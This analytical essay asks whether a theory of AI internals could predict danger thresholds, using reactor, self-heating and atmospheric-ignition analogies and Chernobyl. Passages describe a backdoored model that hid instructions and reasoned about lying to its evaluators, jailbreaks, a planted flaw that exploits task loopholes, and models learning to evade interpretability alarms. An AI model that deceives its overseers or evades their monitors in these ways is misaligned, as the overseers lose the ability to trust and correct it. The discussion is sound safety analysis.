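# Whether a theory of their internal structure could predict when AI systems become dangerous

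## The argument that AI developers lack a theory of failure

Developers of large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, cannot calculate how far a model is from becoming dangerous the way engineers can for a nuclear reactor. A reactor runs on a chain reaction in which splitting atoms release neutrons, some of which split further atoms. Physicists describe the state of the core with the multiplication factor, the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. The reaction dies away below 100 percent and grows above it. At about 100.65 percent, it grows too fast for anyone to intervene. Engineers can subtract the current value from that threshold to find how far the core is from running away. According to *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, a page on the companion site of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*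 (2025), Enrico Fermi went no higher than 100.06 percent with the first reactor, Chicago Pile-1, in 1942, which left a margin of 0.59 of a percentage point.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) hold that no theory exists for predicting when an AI system will enter a dangerous state, meaning a condition in which serious harm is likely. Such a theory would let someone work out in advance, from measurable quantities, when a system will enter that state. They hold that nothing else can substitute for one, and they regard its absence as a reason to stop building more capable systems.

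### What training produces

A neural network is a long calculation whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. Successive layers combine these lists with the weights until the network gives a probability for every possible next token. *How Models Are Made*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, works through an example with 96 layers. The intermediate numbers the network computes are called activations. They change with each input, while the weights stay fixed as the model runs.

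Training sets the weights. The training program compares the network's prediction with the token that really came next and computes a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right token. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69; a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. A procedure called backpropagation then works out how the loss L would change if each weight w moved slightly, and the program shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

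w(new) = w(old) − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small step size. The cycle repeats over trillions of tokens.

Developers know the training procedure exactly, but it contains no instructions for chemistry, arithmetic or deceit. These abilities develop in the weights because they help with prediction. In a trained model's vectors, for example, "sushi" minus "Japan" plus "Germany" lands near "bratwurst", as the UT Austin slides illustrate, though no programmer wrote that rule. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of the field, compared designing the learning algorithm to designing the principle of evolution, in an interview that MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) quotes. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025), Martin Wattenberg of Harvard compares training a model to growing tomatoes, since a gardener can water and weed a plant without knowing how it works.

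Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with older AI programs in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, another page of the companion site. They write that the engineers behind Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could have explained what every number in it meant and predicted with some confidence what changing that number would do. Developers can also read every weight and activation in a language model, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this is understanding at the wrong level. Someone who asks how a car's differential lets two wheels turn at different speeds wants to hear about gears, and an accurate lecture on quantum fields will not help.

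### Where a dangerous state can lie

A model's weights can make it dangerous even while it sits unused on a disk. In January 2024, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published "Sleeper Agents", an experiment in which they trained secret instructions into a model. According to MIRI, the model kept the instructions hidden during evaluation and reasoned, incompetently, about when to lie so that its evaluators would release it. The experiment shows that weights can hold a concealed disposition, but the researchers planted this one on purpose, so it does not show how often ordinary training produces one.

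A model whose weights show no sign of danger can still enter a dangerous state during a single run, through its activations. Jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving help it would otherwise refuse, change the activations but not the weights. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledges that a huge number of jailbreaks are possible and that developers can find one only by chance or by searching for it. He also describes a harmless case in which changing the activations alone changed a model's behaviour. Anthropic's researchers found a feature, a pattern in the activations that stands for a recognisable concept, which corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified it, the model brought up the bridge in conversations about other things.

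The danger can also lie in how a system is configured, including which models run together and what tools and permissions they have. A mistaken command to delete a company's files is only text in a chat window, but it can delete the files if the model has a terminal and an administrator's password. Yudkowsky's list of the difficulties of controlling advanced AI, hosted by MIRI, includes permissions in its description of the dangerous level. One of his examples is a system that can build molecular machinery and is authorised to do so; another is a system with the same ability that can get onto the internet without authorisation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that developers do not know what their models can do when working autonomously with other AI agents. A complete account of the weights would not show what such systems can do, because part of the hazard is outside the network.

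### Predicting, detecting and explaining

The loss of the submersible *Titan* illustrates the difference between three kinds of knowledge that discussions of AI often confuse. OceanGate, which used the submersible to take tourists to the wreck of the *Titanic*, had fitted acoustic sensors and strain gauges to the carbon-fibre hull and cited them in reply to critics. *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, also on the companion site, recounts the events. In January 2018 David Lochridge, the company's director of marine operations, warned that repeated pressure cycles could damage the hull and that monitoring would not be enough, because a hull can fail within milliseconds. OceanGate fired him. On 15 July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang during an ascent, and the gauges registered a permanent change in strain. The company kept diving. On 18 June 2023 the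 hull imploded, killing everyone aboard, and investigators later traced the failure to layers of the hull that the pressure cycles had separated.

Lochridge predicted the type of failure but not the dive on which it would happen. The gauges correctly measured a change in the hull eleven months before the accident, and investigators later explained the implosion. But OceanGate did not act on the measurement because it had no theory relating a change in strain to the hull's remaining strength.

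Most of what researchers can do with a language model's internals is explain or detect its behavior. One striking explanation was of an error already well known in 2024, when many models ranked 9.11 above 9.9. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, examined a small model, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, as it made this mistake. They found that some of the strong activations usually went with dates, the attacks of 11 September and Bible verses, all contexts in which 9.11 does come after 9.9. Suppressing those activations corrected the answer. Yudkowsky praised the demonstration, and added that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program.

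Amodei reports a blind exercise in detecting flaws. A "red team" planted a flaw in a model, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and several "blue teams" had to find out what was wrong. More than one blue team succeeded, and some of those made productive use of tools for examining the network's internals. The blue teams knew the model had a flaw, whereas a developer about to release a model does not know whether it has one.

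Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that even good detectors would help much, partly because of how they expect engineers to respond to them. In *Why not just read the AI's thoughts?*, they expect engineers to retrain a model that sets off an alarm until the alarm stops. This may teach the model to hide the pattern that triggered the alarm rather than lose it.

### The argument in premises

In their response to the book, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the AI safety community has no single standard argument to respond to, and they treat the book as the closest thing to one. The book's reasoning about theory is spread over several texts, and Yudkowsky also made the comparison with reactors in a January 2025 thread on the Chernobyl accident. The argument has the following premises.

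1. Developers make AI systems more capable by scaling them up and by trial and error, without first understanding how the resulting systems work.
2. Nobody has a theory from which to calculate where danger begins.
3. Safe behaviour at one scale is no evidence of safe behaviour at ten times that scale.
4. Therefore developers cannot recognise an unsafe configuration before it fails.

Soares (2023) gives the fullest statement of the first premise in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*. He writes that researchers once hoped to build AI by working out a theory of cognition, but failed, and that their successors got further by training enormous networks on enormous amounts of data. He does not think a return to theory would be safe in itself, because anyone who understands a network well enough to aim it will also see where it wastes effort. He guesses that the large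 gains in capability would come before the large gains in control. One reader of the post accepted the premise but denied that it was alarming, objecting that the Wright brothers had also advanced through patient trials with gliders and had solved the problem of control only once their gliders flew well enough to let them.

The second premise has been prominently denied at least once. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the American president, and later the British Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the opacity of AI models. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied that almost any machine learning researcher should have known this was false. The companion site recounts that a partner at the firm who had made the same claim to the Senate later acknowledged it was untrue, and that the programmer John Carmack, who signed the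 statement, said he had not proofread it.

Amodei's essay is stronger evidence because its author sells the systems. "We do not understand how our own AI creations work," he wrote in April 2025, calling this essentially without precedent in the history of technology. As a result, he wrote, developers "cannot meaningfully predict" harmful behaviour that nobody intended, and so they struggle to rule it out. In June 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column found no AI company that disputed the general point, and in September 2026 it reported that developers still admit they do not fully understand their models.

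Amodei disagrees with the book about the prospects. He would bet strongly that within five to ten years developers will have something like an MRI scan for AI, and Anthropic's stated goal for 2027 is that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks, "can reliably detect most model problems". A company could meet that goal by detecting problems in its current models and still be unable to predict what the next, larger model will do. The goal is also a long way off. Anthropic had identified over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, which would put the share found at about 3 percent or less.

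Yudkowsky and Soares add that not knowing where the threshold lies should not reassure anyone. The companion site has an imaginary dialogue about people who stack uranium bricks without knowing any physics. One speaker argues that there is no reason to worry, since scientists cannot agree on where the danger starts; the other answers that such disagreement is the best reason to stop. That answer seems right as far as it goes, but the second speaker also relies on mathematical models of self-reinforcing heat, all of which imply a critical value somewhere. Nobody has a comparably well-established model for AI, so the second premise, if true, also leaves open whether danger arrives at a sharp threshold, builds up slowly or depends mainly on how people deploy the system.

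The argument depends most on its third premise, which is also the easiest to attack. Yudkowsky's list, in the version that MIRI hosts, says that problems which appear at high levels of intelligence may not show up at lower, safer levels, or may come back after a first patch. This is a more careful claim than "no evidence". His central example is a system that looks better behaved than it is in order to deceive its programmers. A weak system cannot do this, so tests on weak systems will not reveal it. Soares makes the point with a country that is considering a man called Bob as its dictator. The citizens could first make him mock dictator of one town and watch, but Bob faces a different choice in the town, where his neighbours can still beat him up or sack him, than he would in command of an army.

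A commenter on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* grants that the conditions in which mistakes kill differ from those in which they do not, but argues that the two may be similar in the respects that matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. This is a fair reply to the claim that tests at one scale reveal nothing about another, since such tests surely count for something. But the example works because engineers know which differences between the countries matter to a machine, such as the mains voltage. Nobody knows which differences matter for a model ten times larger, so tests on the smaller model provide some evidence about the larger one, but nobody can say how much.

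Even if we grant all three premises, the conclusion depends on a fourth, that only a theory or a failure can reveal an unsafe configuration. People who trust testing and gradual experience deny this. They can accept that nobody understands the networks and still expect to notice problems while they are small.

### Five parts of a predictive theory

Fermi's knowledge of his pile had five parts, and a comparable understanding of AI would need the same five. He could measure the pile's state. He knew the threshold, the value at which the pile would pass from one regime to another, and the margin, the distance between the present value and the threshold. He had an instrument that could read the margin in time to act. He also knew his theory's domain of validity, the conditions under which its predictions had been shown to hold. The last column below shows how Yudkowsky and Soares see the position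 of AI developers.

| Part | Chicago Pile-1 | *Titan*'s hull | Large language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable state | Multiplication factor | Strain in the carbon fibre | No agreed quantity |
| Threshold | About 100.65 percent | Unknown for this hull | Unknown |
| Margin | 0.59 of a percentage point | Unknown | Unknown |
| Instrument | Radiation counters, with minutes to spare | Gauges that registered a change eleven months early | Tests of behaviour; partial readings of activations |
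| Domain of validity | Low power; higher power untried | Not established for repeated deep dives | Not established beyond the models tested |

The first row is harder to fill in for AI than it looks, because the dangers that worry people most are not obviously physical quantities. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* argues that strategic deception is an intentional state, meaning that to call a system deceptive is to attribute beliefs and desires to it. An instrument can directly detect that a person is wet, but not that the person believes it is raining. Interpretability research has so far described algorithms, the steps by which a network turns one set of numbers into another. Researchers would have to connect those algorithms to beliefs and desires before they could use a network's activations to identify deception.

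Soares suggests how outsiders could tell that researchers had a real theory. Researchers would write small programs by hand that do things only trained networks can do so far. They would identify strange faults in a model before anyone ran into them. Several teams with that record would hold competing accounts of how the next model will behave, and a regulator could license an increase in capability to test one of them. Soares acknowledges that the understanding needed to predict faults is mostly, but not entirely, absent today.

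Soares would still worry about the fifth part even after that success. Newtonian mechanics predicted almost everything measured for two centuries, yet it would misdirect a spacecraft travelling near the speed of light. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in the orbit of Mercury. A theory of machine cognition would be based on laboratory models that had no real chance to overpower anyone. Its first test outside that domain would come when a system did have the chance, and Soares does not expect humanity to get a second try if the theory is wrong.

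## How a theory locates a danger threshold: chain reactions and self-heating

Neutrons in Fermi's pile, heat in a heap of stored chemicals and heat in the fireball of an atomic bomb can all produce more of themselves, while some escapes to the surroundings. Each process stays harmless until production exceeds loss, and then it runs away. Physicists can therefore calculate the threshold in advance if they know how production and loss change with measurable quantities such as size and temperature.

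### Neutrons gained and lost

Fermi's team built Chicago Pile-1 mostly from graphite, which slows neutrons and so makes them more likely to split uranium. In *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, Fermi (1952) estimated that an infinitely large pile of the same materials would have a multiplication factor, k, of about 1.054. A real pile loses neutrons through its surface, but a larger pile loses a smaller fraction of them. Chicago Pile-1 would therefore reach k = 1 once it was large enough to limit this loss to about 5 percent.

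The 100.06 percent that Fermi reached corresponds to k = 1.0006. Engineers often express the excess over 1 as reactivity, ρ = (k − 1)/k, which here is also about 0.0006.

That sounds tiny, but in a graphite pile only about a millisecond passes between a neutron's release and the next fission. If all neutrons came out at the moment of fission, their number N would grow as

N(t) = N(0) · exp[(k − 1)t/ℓ]

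where ℓ is the one-millisecond lifetime. The period, meaning the time the reaction takes to grow by a factor of e (about 2.72), would be ℓ/(k − 1), or 1.7 seconds. In half a minute the reaction would become 65 million times stronger, and nobody could control that by hand.

Fortunately, about 0.65 percent of the neutrons arrive late, because fragments of the split atoms release them seconds afterwards. Physicists call these delayed neutrons and the rest prompt neutrons. As long as k stays below about 1.0065, the prompt neutrons cannot keep the reaction going by themselves, and growth has to wait for the delayed ones. The average wait is about 12.5 seconds, which corresponds to a release rate λ of 0.08 per second. If β is the delayed fraction, a standard approximation gives the period as

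T ≈ (β − ρ)/(λρ) = (0.0065 − 0.0006)/(0.08 × 0.0006) ≈ 123 seconds

Physicists call this the one-group formula because it replaces several kinds of fragment with a single average one. Fermi reported a "relaxation time" of about two minutes with the absorbers out, which matches the formula well. But the match is not independent evidence for the theory, because physicists usually determine such a small excess by timing the rise and calculating k from it.

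The formula also shows where control ends. As ρ approaches β, the numerator shrinks towards zero and the period shrinks with it. When ρ reaches β, the pile is prompt critical, and only the millisecond neutron lifetime limits the growth. At a k of 1.02, the reaction would grow by a factor of e every 75 milliseconds.

The companion site of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes the first run as a doubling every two minutes for 28 minutes. That makes 14 doublings, or growth by a factor of about 16,000. Both the two minutes and the 28 minutes are doubtful. Two minutes was the period, and a doubling takes only 0.69 of a period, which is 85 seconds by the formula. Fermi put the doubling time at roughly one minute. The confusion may have started with the official 1945 account, Henry Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, which defined the relaxation time as the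 time to double.

The figure of 28 minutes appears in the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982), but a footnote in the same booklet changes the start time from 3:25 to 3:36 p.m., only 17 minutes before the shutdown at 3:53. Physics Today's *First self-sustaining nuclear reactor* (2015) gives 4.5 minutes. With a two-minute period, the reaction would have grown about tenfold in 4.5 minutes, 5,000-fold in 17 and more than a millionfold in 28. The figure of 16,000 is therefore unreliable. The case for the pile's safety does not depend on it, because the rate of growth is what mattered, and all the accounts agree that people could follow the reaction on a chart.

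### Finding the threshold before reaching it

Fermi did not have to reach criticality to learn where it was. Uranium releases a few neutrons spontaneously, and below criticality each of them starts a chain that dies out after producing, on average,

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

neutrons in all. This comes to 10 neutrons when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. A counter inside the pile therefore clicks faster as the threshold approaches, and the reciprocal of the count falls towards zero.

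Every night the team left an indium foil near the centre of the growing pile, and in the morning they measured its radioactivity. The foil gave 42 counts a minute at layer 15 and 12,400 at layer 54. Fermi corrected for the pile's changing shape by dividing the square of its effective radius by the count. If an endless stack of the material had a k of exactly 1, this ratio would have stayed constant. Instead it fell from 390 at layer 15 to 9.5 at layer 54, and Fermi extended the curve to find the layer where it would reach zero. Straight lines through pairs of his readings give the following estimates of that layer.

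| Layers measured | Layer at which the line reaches zero |
|---|---|
| 15 and 29 | 49 |
| 36 and 45 | 53 |
| 45 and 51 | 54 |
| 51 and 54 | 56 |

Fermi himself estimated that the pile would become critical at about layer 56, and with its absorbers removed it was critical at layer 57. The errors in the early lines were on the safe side, because someone who trusted them would have slowed down too soon.

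Herbert Anderson, who ran the night shift, recalls in *The Legacy of Fermi and Szilard* that each day Fermi used the latest count to revise his estimate of how much bigger the pile had to be. They knew beforehand that layer 57 would be enough and that Anderson's crew would finish it on the night of 1 December. Fermi made Anderson promise to take the measurement, lock all the cadmium in place and go to bed.

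The calculations made before construction were much less accurate. The team had planned a sphere of about 75 layers, based on experiments with smaller piles that could not sustain a reaction. According to Smyth, the real pile became critical at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimate required. Fermi concluded that the small-pile experiments had underestimated k by 0.003 or 0.004. That error is small for a new branch of physics, but it is about half of the 0.0065 that separates criticality from prompt criticality. The estimates also erred in the unsafe direction, because the team had worried about running out of uranium before the pile worked and so allowed for a larger pile than they needed. A crew that built to the drawings without absorbers or counters would have crossed the threshold some nineteen layers before they expected to finish. Fermi could predict the shape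 of the curve from theory, but he needed measurements on the pile itself to find where the curve would end.

Fermi repeated the procedure on 2 December with the last cadmium rod. George Weil pulled it out in steps, and after each one Fermi predicted the level at which the pile would settle. At 10:37 a.m., with 13 feet of the rod still inside, he pointed to a spot on the chart where the pen would level off, and a few minutes later it did. Anderson writes that Fermi compared every reading with his prediction from the previous step and used the difference to improve the next prediction. In the afternoon he asked for the rod to be pulled out another foot and told Arthur Compton, who directed the project in Chicago, that this time the trace would keep climbing. Nobody had ever seen a pile do that. Fermi had predicted a change of regime using only measurements taken before it, and people who ask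 for a theory of dangerous AI want the same kind of prediction.

### Rods, a rope and an axe

The companion site concludes that disaster at Chicago "was avoided by understanding, not by safety theater". The theatre it has in mind consists of inspectors, rulebooks and paperwork, and it mentions emergency cadmium only in passing. The pile had no radiation shield and no cooling system, as the U.S. Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical* points out. But the team had several ways to stop the reaction:

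- Cadmium strips, which absorb neutrons, ran through slots in the pile. Any one of them could hold it below criticality. When nobody was taking measurements the strips stayed in place behind padlocks, and only Anderson and Walter Zinn, who ran the day shift, had keys.
- Magnetic catches held safety rods outside the pile. Three separate detectors could each release them, and a weight would then pull them in within about two seconds.
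- Motors drove a regulating rod, which took 20 seconds to go in.
- A weighted emergency rod nicknamed "Zip" hung on a rope, and Norman Hilberry stood by to cut the rope with an axe.
- Three men on a platform above the pile were ready to flood it with a cadmium solution.

In an appendix to Fermi's report, the physicists who designed the controls wrote that an "initial lack of knowledge" about how the pile would behave had led them to prepare an elaborate system. But in a recollection that Argonne National Laboratory quotes, Hilberry called his own role "a lot of nonsense" because everyone knew the science would be right. Events gave his view some support, since the team found manual control so easy that they made little use of the automatic regulator.

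One automatic rod slammed into the pile shortly before lunch that day, but only because someone had set its trip level too low. The two accounts of how the run ended differ, but neither describes the pile being rescued from a runaway reaction. Anderson remembers Fermi ordering "Zip in!", whereas Fermi reported that the automatic safety device shut the pile down at about half a watt.

The claim on the companion site is half right. Rods that take two seconds to fall are ample protection against a reaction with a period of two minutes, but almost useless against one with a period of 75 milliseconds. The designers had to know about delayed neutrons to know that their rods would be fast enough. Without that knowledge, the same rods would have given them false confidence. But they built the rods because they thought the theory might be missing something.

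It lacked at least one quantity that matters a great deal in a working reactor, the temperature coefficient, which describes how k changes as a pile warms up. Nobody had measured it yet. If k rises with temperature, a small surge heats the pile, which makes the surge larger. Anderson calls measuring the coefficient a long-standing and difficult problem, and says the team solved it after the first run by opening a window and letting cold air into the finished pile. Fermi could run his experiment without this measurement because half a watt barely warms hundreds of tons of graphite.

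Another gap appeared in 1944 at Hanford, where much more powerful reactors made plutonium. Xenon, a by-product of fission, absorbed so many neutrons that it suppressed the reaction. This unexpected effect weakened the reactor, but according to the companion site, an unknown effect that strengthened a reaction could have ruined part of Chicago.

Compton did not see how the pile could explode like a bomb, but he worried that an accident might release radioactive material in the middle of a city. The official historians later called the decision to go ahead a gamble. It was a fairly good one, because Fermi kept the power low enough that the effects he had not measured were small. To do that, he had to know which conditions he had not tested.

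### Heaps that heat themselves

Fermi compared a chain reaction to a rubbish heap catching fire by spontaneous combustion, in an article that the U.S. Department of Energy reprints. The Soviet chemist Nikolai Semenov developed a theory of such fires in the late 1920s, and David Frank-Kamenetskii extended it about a decade later. Coal, hay and many industrial chemicals react slowly at ordinary temperatures and give off a little heat. As the material warms, the reaction speeds up almost exponentially, while heat escapes only in proportion to how much hotter the material is than its surroundings.

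In Semenov's simplest case the whole heap has a single temperature. Let T₀ be the absolute temperature of the surroundings, R the gas constant and E the activation energy, which measures how steeply the reaction rate climbs with temperature. It is convenient to measure the heap's own warming, θ, in units of RT₀²/E. At a steady temperature, heat lost equals heat produced:

θ = ψ · exp(θ)

Here ψ measures how much heat the material produces at the temperature of its surroundings, relative to how easily it loses heat. The equation can hold only if ψ equals θ · exp(−θ), which reaches its maximum of 1/e, or about 0.37, at θ = 1. If ψ is above 0.37, no steady temperature exists, and the heap keeps warming until it ignites or runs out of reactant. For an activation energy of 100 kilojoules per mole and surroundings at 27°C, one unit of θ is about 7.5 degrees, so a heap of this kind can be only a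 few degrees warmer than its surroundings and still be close to the threshold.

Frank-Kamenetskii allowed the centre to be hotter than the surface. His dimensionless parameter is

δ = (E/RT₀²) · (q r²/κ)

where q is the heat that each cubic metre produces at the surrounding temperature, r is the radius (or half the thickness of a slab) and κ is the thermal conductivity. A steady state exists only while δ is below a critical value that depends on shape: about 0.88 for a slab, 2.0 for a long cylinder and 3.3 for a sphere. The chemistry enters only through δ, so the same three numbers apply to any material that meets the theory's assumptions.

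Since δ is proportional to the square of the radius, doubling the radius quadruples δ. Suppose a powder has the activation energy above, conducts heat at 0.1 watts per metre per degree and produces 3 watts per cubic metre at 27°C. A ball of this powder with a radius of half a metre has a δ of 1.0. It settles less than two degrees above its surroundings and could sit in a warehouse at 27°C indefinitely. A ball with a radius of one metre has a δ of 4.0, which is past the critical value, so it will eventually ignite. The smaller ball can ignite too if the warehouse is at 37°C, because the faster reaction raises its δ to 3.4.

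A warehouse manager who knew only that the small heap had been fine would have no reason to expect a fire in the large one. With the theory, the manager could use the small heap to calculate how large a heap can safely be. If the small heap has a δ of 1.0, the largest safe radius at that temperature is 0.5 metres times the square root of 3.3, or about 0.9 metres.

The third premise of the argument about AI is that safe behaviour at one scale is no evidence about behaviour at ten times that scale. For self-heating materials, that premise is false as stated. A small test is excellent evidence about a large heap for anyone who knows how the danger grows with size, though poor evidence otherwise. Laboratories usually use this relationship by heating baskets of different sizes in an oven and finding the temperature at which each ignites. From the results they work out E and the other material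 constants, then calculate how much of the material people can safely store at ordinary temperatures.

The theory assumes one main reaction, plenty of unreacted material, a surface at the temperature of the surroundings and heat that moves only by conduction. A safety engineer has to check these assumptions, because damp, draughts or a second reaction that starts at a higher temperature can make its prediction wrong. Heat also takes four times as long to cross a heap of twice the radius, so a large heap that will eventually overheat may look normal for weeks, and an inspection timed for a small heap can end too early to detect the problem.

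### A danger that calculation ruled out

While physicists were designing the atomic bomb, Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might heat the air enough for its nitrogen nuclei to fuse, and that the energy from this fusion might heat more air until the whole atmosphere burned. The physicists could not test this on a small scale, and discovering it by accident would have been catastrophic. Los Alamos physicists examined and dismissed the idea before the first bomb test in July 1945. *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a 1946 Los Alamos report (LA-602) by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller himself, sets out the case against it.

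They compared the rate at which nitrogen fusion would add energy to hot air with the rate at which the air would lose it. In air that hot, electrons separate from their atoms and gain energy from the nuclei. As the electrons swerve past nuclei, they emit radiation, which carries the energy away before it can cause more fusion. The reaction could spread only if the gain exceeded this loss at some temperature.

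Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so Konopinski, Marvin and Teller deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed that essentially every sufficiently energetic collision would cause fusion, and that each fusion would release the most energy it could. Even then, energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, is in the thousands at the lower temperatures they considered. It falls steeply as the air gets hotter, reaching a minimum of about 1.6 just above a temperature equivalent to 10 million electron volts.

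The physicists acknowledged that a factor of 1.6 was disquietingly small when all life on Earth was at stake, but they had other reasons for confidence. That temperature is over a hundred billion degrees, far beyond what a fission bomb can reach. A bomb would also have to heat a very large volume of air, because the helium nuclei released by fusion travel about 57 metres before they stop, and much of their energy would escape from a smaller fireball. By their estimate, only a bomb with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres could create these conditions. Electrons would also lose energy by colliding with light, which the factor of 1.6 does not take into account.

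This calculation was easier than Fermi's in one respect. Fermi needed k to within a fraction of a percent, because he meant to work just past criticality. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller needed only an upper limit on the gains and a lower limit on the losses, so they could replace an unknown fusion rate with an unrealistically high one and still get an answer. But such a bound covers only the processes that people think to include. The Castle Bravo bomb test of 1954 was far more powerful than predicted because its designers had left out a reaction. LA-602 itself leaves open a remote possibility that the air could burn in some less simple way, and warns that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might contaminate the atmosphere worldwide. It calls further work highly desirable, because its argument was complicated and its experimental basis was weak.

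On the five-part yardstick, the three cases differ most in what anyone could measure as the danger approached. The pile gave a new reading every day and the heap gives a slow one, but the atmosphere would have given none, so the calculation had to be right without measurements to check it. Fermi had all five parts, though the fifth covered only low power. The heap and the atmosphere score as follows.

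| Part | Self-heating heap | Ignition of the atmosphere |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable state | Yes: δ, from size, temperature and oven tests | Partly: ratio of losses to gains, by calculation only |
| Threshold | Yes: 0.88, 2.0 or 3.3, depending on shape | Yes: a ratio of 1 |
| Margin | Yes, for a known material and store | Partly: at least a factor of 1.6, on pessimistic assumptions |
| Instrument | Partly: thermometers, if someone watches for long enough | No |
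| Domain of validity | Yes, where conduction dominates and one reaction produces the heat | Partly: covers the modes of burning that the physicists considered |

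## When the theory existed and the accident still happened: Chernobyl and Castle Bravo

By 1986 nuclear engineers had more than four decades of experience with the theory that Fermi used at Chicago. On 26 April of that year, the fourth reactor at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine still went out of control and exploded. Physicists understood most of what went wrong, but the operators did not. Yudkowsky has compared the accident with AI development. In Castle Bravo, the American hydrogen bomb test of 1954, by contrast, the explosion was stronger than predicted because the calculation was incomplete.

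In its 1986 report on Chernobyl, the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisory group largely accepted the Soviet explanation, which blamed the operators. Its second report, *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7, shifted much of the blame to the reactor's design. It reprints the findings of a Soviet commission under Nikolai Shteynberg, which compared the design with the safety rules of its time and traced what the designers had known.

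### More steam, more power

Chernobyl's reactors were RBMKs, a Soviet design. Graphite slowed the neutrons, and ordinary water carried off the heat, boiling as it rose through tubes in the graphite. Since the graphite did most of the slowing, the water affected the chain reaction mainly by absorbing neutrons, and steam absorbs far fewer. More boiling could therefore mean more neutrons, more power and still more boiling. Engineers call the steam bubbles voids, and the void coefficient is the change in reactivity for a given change in the proportion of steam. When it is positive, more boiling increases reactivity.

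The RBMK's coefficient changed as its fuel aged. With fresh fuel and a full set of fixed absorbers, losing all the coolant would have reduced reactivity by 2β (one β is enough to make a reactor prompt critical). To get more energy out of the fuel, the designers let operators remove the absorbers as the fuel burned. After that, losing all the coolant would have added 4 to 5β. If reactivity rose in proportion to the steam, turning a fifth to a quarter of the water into steam would have added one β.

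The designers had calculated that reactivity would rise by only 2β as the water began to boil away, then fall below zero as the last of it went, so the reactor would shut itself down. Measurements from 1973 onwards were evidence against this. When engineers started up the first RBMK at Leningrad that year, the void effect rose from −0.22β with 211 absorbers in place to +5.1β with 32. Engineers found nearly the same range at Chernobyl's first two reactors, and a calculation in 1980 also gave about 5β for a core full of steam. In 1976 the authorities had switched to richer fuel and added local automatic controls to make the reactor steadier, but as the richer fuel burned, the effect gradually rose back towards 5β.

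Shteynberg's commission concluded that the designers, the plants and the regulator had not given these results proper importance or looked for an explanation. Nobody had measured or calculated the coefficient below half power, and no rule stopped anyone from running a reactor there. The IAEA found that the operators did not know the coefficient grew as they pulled out control rods.

### How xenon drew the rods out

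The Chernobyl accident happened during a safety test of whether a turbine coasting to a halt after a power cut could keep the cooling pumps going. The senior officer that night was Anatoly Dyatlov, the station's deputy chief engineer for operations. His *How it was* (1991) says that the staff had halved the reactor's power and stopped one of its two turbines by noon on 25 April, but the grid dispatcher then forbade any further reduction until 11 p.m. because another power station was late in starting.

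The delay mattered because of xenon, the neutron absorber that had surprised the engineers at Hanford in 1944. Most of it forms over several hours from the decay of iodine, another fission product, and neutrons destroy it. When operators reduce power, there are fewer neutrons to destroy xenon, while iodine made at the higher power keeps decaying into it. The xenon therefore builds up, and the operators have to withdraw control rods to keep the reaction going.

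At 12:28 a.m., during a switch between control systems, the reactor's power fell to 30 megawatts of heat, when the test required 700. In 1986 the IAEA attributed the drop to operator error, but in 1992 it reported that the cause was unknown. The operators raised the power to 200 megawatts, about 6 percent of full power, by withdrawing most of the control rods, and decided to run the test at that level.

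The operators understood xenon well enough to compensate for it, but had little or no experience of controlling a reactor so unevenly poisoned at such low power. The automatic system that used detectors inside the core worked only above 10 percent of full power. Below that, they relied on detectors outside the core, all at mid-height, which could not show how the power was divided between top and bottom. This was a serious gap in a core seven metres high and nearly twelve across. Xenon had built up in the middle, and the upper and lower halves were running almost as two separate reactors.

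### A margin that took ten minutes to read

RBMK operators had a number called the operating reactivity margin, which was how much reactivity the core would gain if they withdrew every control rod, expressed as a number of standard rods. A margin of 30 meant that the rods in the core were absorbing as many neutrons as 30 standard rods would.

According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, operators needed the chief engineer's permission to continue with fewer than 26 control rods in the core, and had to shut the reactor down with fewer than 15. The authorities had added these limits after an accident at Leningrad in 1975, and staff at Chernobyl and other plants understood that the limits were meant to keep enough rods in the core to even out the power. An operator who believed this would regard having too few rods as a problem of controlling how power was distributed in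 the core.

The limit also had two purposes related to the danger of a runaway. The void coefficient rose as the margin fell, an effect the reactor's design institute had listed in a 1980 study. A low margin also weakened the emergency shutdown, because rods hanging above the core have to travel before they absorb many neutrons. Calculations after the accident showed that with a margin of about 30 rods, the emergency system quickly introduced a strong negative reactivity. With 15, it removed less than one β in the first six seconds. With 7, it *added* reactivity for the first eight seconds.

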